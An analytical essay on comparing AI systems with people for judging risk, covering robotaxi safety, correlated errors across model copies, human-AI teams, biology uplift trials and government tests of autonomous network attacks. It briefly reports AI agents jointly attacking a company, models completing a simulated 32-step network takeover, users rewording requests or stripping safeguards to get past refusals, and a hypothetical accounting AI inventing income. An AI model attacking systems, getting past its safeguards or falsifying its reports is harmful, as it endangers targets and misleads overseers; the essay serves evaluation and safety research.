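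RAND's 2016 commentary had already pointed out that the opposite could happen, and a crash by an immature car could cause enough anger to stop the industry. Something similar happened to Cruise, a Waymo competitor, in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which struck her and dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. California suspended Cruise's permits, and the company's owner, General Motors, gave up on robotaxis the following year. But Cruise had also withheld information about the dragging from regulators, so the crash alone doesn't explain what followed.

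Surveys suggest that most people want far more than a 10% improvement. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of risk from either human-driven or self-driving cars. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be tolerable. Half of the respondents hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than today's. Waymo's rate of injury crashes is five to six times lower than human drivers', so its risk would be tolerable by this standard if the same held for deaths.

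One reason for these demands is that most people think they drive better than average, as Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan found in an American survey (2021). To them, a car slightly safer than the average driver seems less safe than driving themselves. Most of them can't be much better than average, so this is a poor reason for a strict standard. Wanting a margin of safety is more defensible when nobody has yet measured the death rate and the machine may fail in ways that no one has seen.

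Koopman expects the public to compare robotaxis with people one incident at a time, whatever the overall statistics show. He admits that this isn't the best approach if the only aim is to reduce total harm. But courts already judge human drivers this way. Twenty years of safe driving won't excuse a driver who passes a stopped school bus. Judging each incident can also reveal a dangerous habit long before it shows up in the death rate. However, using this standard to decide whether to allow driverless cars at all could keep human drivers on the road who would kill more people than the cars would.

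### The same average and a different worst day

Even if a machine has the same average risk as the people it replaces, the total harm may change. If robotaxis crashed as often per mile as human drivers, a service cheap enough to increase driving by 20% would also increase crashes by 20%. Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, so they would have to drive more than five times as far as the people they replaced before the number of such crashes rose. Waymo's website gives the threshold as an 80% increase in total driving, which is much too low.

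The larger problem is that copies of a machine can all fail together. Suppose a thousand people each handle one case a day and independently get 1% of cases wrong. They make ten errors a day on average, and the chance of more than 30 in a day is less than one in a million. Suppose instead that a thousand copies of one model do the work, that they all fail on the same 1% of cases, and that on any given day they all face the same kind of case. They make no errors on 99 days out of 100 and a thousand errors on the remaining day.

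The average is still ten errors a day. But if a hospital can rescue 50 patients a day from bad decisions, the people's errors will never exceed that capacity in practice, while the copies' errors will leave 950 patients without help about once every hundred days. Equal average risk means equal harm only if the damage from each error doesn't depend on how many others happen at the same time.

Real systems usually fall between these extremes. If *n* workers each err with probability *p*, and the correlation between any two workers' errors is *ρ*, the variance of the daily number of errors is

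*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

The standard deviation, the square root of this, measures how much the number of errors typically varies. For a thousand workers with a 1% error rate, the standard deviation is about 3 when the errors are independent and about 99 when they coincide completely. A correlation of only 0.1 raises it to about 32, ten times the value for independent errors.

Driverless cars have provided small examples. In December 2023 a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that was being towed backwards. A few minutes later another Waymo car hit the same pickup, apparently because its software made the same error in predicting the pickup's movement. Two years later a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, but so many sent confirmation requests to remote staff at once that some waited in the road and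 blocked traffic.

Using models from different companies may not make their errors independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had four options and the models chose among the wrong ones at random, they would agree only a third of the time. Models with the same developer or design made more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models also tended to share errors even when their developers and designs were different. Some of this agreement may come from questions with one tempting wrong answer, which would mislead people too. The models are also older than those in use now. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a second supplier's model will catch the first one's mistakes.

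Copies can also pursue a harmful goal together. In July 2026, for example, about 700 AI agents joined a single attack on an outside company.

Human failures are not fully independent either. Ice can make thousands of drivers skid on the same morning, and doctors who trained from the same textbook may share its mistakes. Copies are also easier to correct after a failure, because one update can fix them all. Waymo changed the software across its fleet after the collisions with the pickup, whereas nobody can retrain every human driver in a few weeks. This advantage helps most when a fault causes a small accident first, and helps little if the first failure is a disaster. A faulty update can also spread as quickly as a good one.

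### Different errors as a second check

When a machine works alongside people, it helps if its errors differ from theirs. Radpour (2026) makes this argument in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, replying to a study that judged AI models unsafe for laboratory work because none identified more than 70% of hazards. He thinks that result is weak evidence about safety in a laboratory where a person is also looking for hazards. A model doesn't get tired at night or stop noticing a danger it has seen every day for months, so it may catch what a person misses.

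If a person notices 80% of hazards, a model notices 70% and their errors are independent, both will miss 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%, of hazards, compared with 20% for the person alone. For a tired person who notices only half of the hazards, the same model reduces the share missed from 50% to 15%. A model well below human level can therefore make a laboratory safer if it checks people's work rather than replacing them.

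These figures depend on the errors being independent, which Radpour assumes and does not measure. Together, the person and the model could miss anywhere from none of the hazards, if they never overlook the same one, to 20%, if the model overlooks every hazard the person does and so adds nothing. A model that reasons or learns to respond as people do is more likely to miss the same hazards they do. Advocates of human-like design have to weigh this drawback against the benefit of being able to predict what the system will do.

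People may also become less careful once they know that a machine is checking. In the first example, if the person's detection rate fell from 80% to 60%, the pair would miss 12% of hazards, still fewer than the 20% the person originally missed alone. The benefit would disappear only if the person's rate fell to about 33%. Radpour treats false alarms as a nuisance compared with a missed hazard, but people who hear many false alarms may start to ignore real ones.

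He cites research in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. The wider evidence is more mixed. In a review of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining people and AI is therefore not always the safest arrangement.

This also limits what we can decide by comparing AI with people. According to the essay *Humanitas ex machina*, an AI accountant that is 80% as good as a human one and costs 1% as much might be worth having, depending on how it falls short. Clumsy advice about overspending would be tolerable, but inventing income to balance the accounts would not. Two systems with the same score can therefore need quite different supervision.

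### Who answers for the harm

Society accepts the risk from human drivers partly because it can hold them responsible. A careless driver may be injured, lose a licence or go to prison, and can usually foresee this. These consequences do not deter a driving program. If deterrence is part of why society accepts the risk from human drivers, a program that only matches their crash rate does not meet all the conditions for that acceptance.

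Responsibility can move to the company instead. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for how the car drives while the system is in control, and makes the company behind the system responsible for how it drives. The FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement from the international federation of motoring organisations, calls on regulators to keep responsibility and liability clear under the new UN rules. Otherwise the passenger, the manufacturer and the software supplier could each blame the others.

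A company may respond to liability better than a driver. It can study every crash, change its whole fleet and calculate what accidents will cost, while most drivers never have a serious crash to learn from. The fate of Cruise also gives other companies a strong reason to be careful and to tell regulators what happened.

Deterrence of this kind works less well for rare disasters, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $1 billion runs a system with a 1% chance each year of a failure that would do $20 billion of damage. The expected damage is $200 million a year, but the company's expected loss is only $10 million. It has little financial reason to spend more than that on prevention, even though spending much more would be worthwhile. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers were willing to cover the full amount and could estimate the risk. Ordinary motor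 insurers don't face the same difficulty, because large numbers of drivers almost never claim at once.

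## Human comparisons in tests for dangerous capabilities

In tests for dangerous capabilities, a developer should consider stronger safeguards when a model matches human ability. A language model that matches an experienced virologist at laboratory problems is a cause for concern, because most people who might want to make a dangerous virus lack that experience. This differs from tests of driving systems, where matching a careful human driver may mean that the risk is acceptable and the system is fit for the road.

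In tests for dangerous capabilities, underestimating a model is worse than overestimating it. An unusually weak comparison group of doctors makes a medical product look better than it is, but an unusually weak group of virologists makes a model look more dangerous than it is, which errs on the side of caution. Tests can easily underestimate a model when it refuses to answer. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks, found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of its questions about especially worrying human pathogens. On the few it answered, which may have been easier, it outscored OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5. Counting refusals as wrong answers would make it look as if the model lacked the knowledge, and users can sometimes get past a refusal by rewording the request.

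Researchers use people in these tests in three ways. They compare a system with an expert, compare people who have the system with similar people who don't, and estimate how long a person would need for a task the system has completed. The second comparison measures uplift, the gain people get from having the system. A system can do well on one comparison and badly on another.

### Virologists and the Virology Capabilities Test

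SecureBio's 2025 Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about practical laboratory work, such as finding out why an experiment failed. Some include images. The test focuses on methods that could be used in medicine or misused, but leaves out openly hazardous material.

Experts averaged 21.1% on the text-only questions, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). In April 2026, a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on the full test. These figures cover different sets of questions, so the gap between them is approximate. In SecureBio's comparison with individual experts, which is better evidence, GPT-5.5 outperformed every expert who had taken the test, although experts often answer only some of the questions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had already done the same.

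The experts could know virology well and still have a low average, because an answer on this kind of test counts only if it picks out all the correct statements and no others. Suppose each question has five statements and an expert judges each one correctly 73% of the time. If the errors are independent, the expert gets all five right only 0.73⁵, or about 21%, of the time. To score about 52%, a model needs to judge 88% of the statements correctly. The model would still be clearly better, but the gap in scores is larger than the gap in accuracy on individual statements.

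### Novices in a laboratory

Measuring uplift is harder because it takes people, equipment and time. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of its kind. From June to August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked on their own in a Massachusetts laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have the internet without AI. The models ran without their usual safety filters.

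Everyone received the same goals but no instructions for reaching them. The core tasks, in order, were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together they stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three.

The other results were slightly more favourable to AI. Of the people with access to AI, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.059). The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the later tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group reached 21 of them. Assembling DNA went less well, because the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials.

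So few people finished the core sequence that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore pooled results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made people 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is evidence against a tenfold uplift but is compatible with a doubling or no benefit.

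The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so it provides little evidence about whether a novice could do the whole job. The models it used are also old, as participants started with systems such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4 and got GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

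### A network attack that takes 20 human hours

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones" to test whether a model can carry out a long cyberattack alone. The model starts with access to one part of the network and has to complete 32 steps to take over the rest. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish.

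| Model | When AISI reported the result | Runs finished |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | late April 2026 | 2 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Newer version of Mythos Preview | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |

The earlier GPT-5.5 result comes from Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), and the May results come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Ten runs are too few to rank the models precisely, because a model that finishes three out of ten could have a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. But the change from no completed attacks to several is clear, and the newer Mythos Preview finished a second simulated attack that no model had completed before.

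The 20 hours indicate how much skilled work the system can do without help. Like METR's time horizon, the figure doesn't measure how long the system itself takes. It also doesn't show that the system could attack a well-protected company, because the simulated network has no active defenders and setting off alarms carries no penalty. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them.

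### Why experts' scores do not predict uplift

The virology result and the laboratory trial seem to conflict, even allowing for the different ages of the models, because a model that outperforms experts should be a valuable adviser to a novice. But in the virology test, experts have already identified the problem and described it in technical terms, whereas a novice has to notice that something is wrong, ask a useful question, recognise a bad answer and carry out a good one by hand.

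Suppose a novice asks the right question 60% of the time, correctly decides whether to trust the answer 60% of the time, and carries out the advice successfully half the time. Even with a model that is always right, the novice succeeds only 18% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5). Improving the model further cannot raise that rate, because the novice makes all the remaining mistakes.

The participants' behaviour fits this explanation. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because it is easier to learn a manual technique by watching someone than by reading. Of the people with AI, 40% never gave it an image to analyse. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so encouraging people to use AI more might not have helped.

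A 2026 study by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, removed the manual work by setting biology tasks that people could do on a computer. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices without it, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But the models often did better alone than novices did using them, so some of a model's ability is evidently lost in communication even when the task involves no manual work.

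The simulated cyberattack involves no such loss, because the model takes every step itself. Its result is therefore closer to the harm AISI worries about than a score on written questions would be. The result is still uncertain because the simulated network is easier to attack than many real networks.

Results for novices also don't apply to people with more training. SecureBio thinks GPT-5.5 is probably less useful to novices because it gives only general guidance on risky subjects, but that the same guidance might help an experienced scientist choose a direction or find the main obstacle. Such a scientist can judge the answers and already has the laboratory skills. Hong and colleagues recruited people specifically for their lack of experience, so their small estimate of uplift doesn't show that the uplift for experts would also be small.

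### Danger below human level

A system much worse than an expert can still be dangerous if it is cheap enough to run many times. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts the cost of a full-length run on The Last Ones at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. The last two are open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

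Imagine a model that finishes an attack in only 1% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − 0.99^*n*

A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 independent attempts. At $1.19 each, those attempts would cost $357, while an expert charging $100 an hour for 20 hours would cost $2,000. An attacker might therefore prefer the model despite its low success rate.

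This calculation assumes the model has some chance of success on each attempt. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until about step 11 and then stalled. If it stalled because it lacks a necessary skill, 300 attempts would all fail at the same point. The calculation also assumes that failed attempts have no consequences. In a defended network, the first few could alert staff, who then block the rest. In a biology laboratory, each one uses up materials and perhaps weeks of work, so cheap advice does less to make repeated attempts practical.

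Many people making one attempt each can have the same effect as one person making many attempts. Suppose 10,000 people each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of carrying out some harmful plan, so that ten succeed on average. If AI makes each person 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the average rises to 14, although almost everyone still fails and nobody comes close to expert ability. Whether four more successes are tolerable depends on how much harm each one does, which a comparison with experts doesn't measure.

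Speed matters mainly when someone is trying to stop the attack. An expert who needs 20 hours gives defenders a working day or more to notice, while a system that finishes in one hour may leave them too little time, even if it makes more mistakes.

The gap between weaker models and the best ones also offers only temporary protection. AISI found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. Developers cannot withdraw an open-weight model once people have copied it, and users can often remove its safeguards. AISI had not established whether open models would match the large improvements that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

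### What to compare with above human level

Once a system outperforms every available expert, comparing it with experts again gives the same result however much it improves. SecureBio tries to avoid this in its World Class Biology test by asking 96 questions about things that only a handful of people know. The pre-release GPT-5.5 scored 53.2% and outperformed every expert except one, who had answered only two questions. The test can still measure progress up to 100%, but it can no longer measure how far ahead of people the model is.

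AISI has the same shortage of long tasks as METR. In its separate collection of short hacking tasks, only six take experts eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with a strict limit on how much text it could process. Without that limit, models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a time horizon.

AISI's planned simulations with active defenders would test whether an AI attacker succeeds against people and tools that try to stop it. The results would remain informative however far the system surpasses human attackers, so this comparison would stay useful for longer than a ranking against them. Better defences could also lower the measured danger, as they would in reality, whereas such a ranking wouldn't reflect them.

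Developers can also compare a new model with an older one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 notes that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released and rated as posing very low alignment risk. This is a sensible way to avoid repeating work, but any error in the earlier assessment carries over to the new model. Small increases can also accumulate. If five successive models each add 20% to a dangerous ability, none looks very different from the one before, but the last has about 2.5 times the original model's ability.

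### Thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

A developer's safety framework states which capabilities would require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry by what a novice could do with a model's help, compared with the tools available in 2021. The fixed date keeps small increases from adding up unnoticed. Ordinary tools now include AI models that may already provide some of the help, so a new model compared with current tools could appear to add little.

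This is a threshold for uplift, so scores on the virology test are only indirect evidence about it. Even the laboratory trial doesn't settle whether the models of mid-2025 had crossed it. OpenAI's wording requires "meaningful" assistance, and Hong and colleagues point out that researchers have not agreed on how much uplift to novices is meaningful. A 1.4-fold increase may or may not qualify, and the estimate is very uncertain.

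Thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research use human jobs as the unit of measurement. A model reaches OpenAI's High level for self-improvement if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. Anthropic formerly had a threshold for fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework refers to automating the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost.

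Anthropic's 2026 policy instead refers to an effect, a sustained doubling of the pace of AI research. A simple formula shows why a human job and a doubled pace are different tests. If AI makes a share *f* of the work *s* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 / [(1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*]

Suppose AI makes 60% of a company's research work six times as fast. Research as a whole then goes 1/(0.4 + 0.1), or 2, times as fast, even if no system can replace a single researcher. That company would have crossed Anthropic's newer threshold but not its older one. Now suppose a system at another company can fully replace entry-level researchers, but their work accounts for only 10% of the time a project takes. Even if that work became instantaneous, the project would go only 1.11 times as fast, so this company would have crossed the older threshold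 but not the newer one.

The doubled pace is more directly related to the danger, because rapid progress leaves less time to test each new model, no matter who or what causes that progress. But it is hard to measure, because research may also speed up when a company buys more chips or hires more people, and a sustained increase is visible only after it has lasted for some time. By contrast, a developer can test a model on a researcher's tasks before releasing it.

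A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level for self-improvement if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if for several months it produces new generations of models in a fifth of the time that took in 2024. Letting either kind of evidence trigger the level is safer than relying on one alone, because a test of ability could give an early warning and a measurement of pace could catch a danger that the test missed.

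### Testing people and AI together

If harm usually comes from a person using a system, the most direct test is to observe the two together. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that such tests should be a standard part of AI evaluation, mainly because testing AI alone encourages developers to replace people rather than help them. They point out that misuse tests already assess a person and an AI system as a team, and they think testing the AI alone would greatly underestimate the risk.

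A model's test scores can also overestimate how much it helps people. High scores on biology tests led people to expect far more uplift than Hong and colleagues found. In their companion survey, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of people with AI would complete the core sequence, but only 5.2% did. Testing teams of people and AI is useful in either case, because a developer needs to know about both overestimates and underestimates.

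Haupt and Brynjolfsson made a related argument in *AI Should Not Be an Imitation Game* (2025). *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) summarises it as a call for researchers to move from testing AI alone to "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks together. (The name is unrelated to the Centaur model of human choices.) Kulveit and colleagues describe the argument as mainly economic, since it seeks to keep human work valuable. Kulveit and colleagues themselves emphasise abilities that tests of AI alone rarely reward, such as asking a useful question or admitting uncertainty.

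They suggest starting with real software problems and four conditions: a person alone, AI alone, the two working at the same time, and the two taking turns. Researchers would record how many problems were solved in each condition, how quickly, and whether people accepted good suggestions and rejected bad ones. The AI-alone condition is important because Zhang, Knight and colleagues found that a novice can make a model's results worse. For a dangerous task, such a result would mean the greater risk comes from letting the system work by itself.

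The main objection to trials with human participants is how much time they take. Hong and colleagues' trial used more than 22,000 hours of participants' time, and its results were published six months after it ended. OpenAI released a new leading model before the trial was over. SecureBio had access to the pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 for eight days, which was enough for several tests of the model alone but not for a laboratory trial. A developer would release very few models if it waited for a trial of each, but without waiting it would learn about uplift only after a model was in use.

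Kulveit and colleagues answer that not every version needs a full trial. They propose quick tests of AI alone for screening, simulated users for the next stage, and real participants when a system is close to deployment. Simulated users are the weakest part of this plan. The researchers accept that such simulations probably understate people's biases, tiredness and variety, and recommend them only for early work. The problem is worse in biology, because a model imitating a novice can reproduce a badly worded question but not a laboratory mistake such as contaminating a dish of cells.

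Trials with real people have validity problems too. Participants differ in how well they use AI, so a trial may measure their skill with chatbots as much as the model's value. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure that skill first. A questionnaire about trust or mental effort may be reliable in a small study but impractical for hundreds of systems, and nobody yet knows whether conversation records can replace it.

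Researchers cannot ethically ask people to make a weapon, so they choose a harmless task that needs similar skills. The participants are also substitutes for real attackers, and paid students lack a determined attacker's motive, money and choice of helpers. An attacker might persist for years. They might also recruit someone who already knows how to grow cells, which would remove one of the obstacles that stopped most of the novices.
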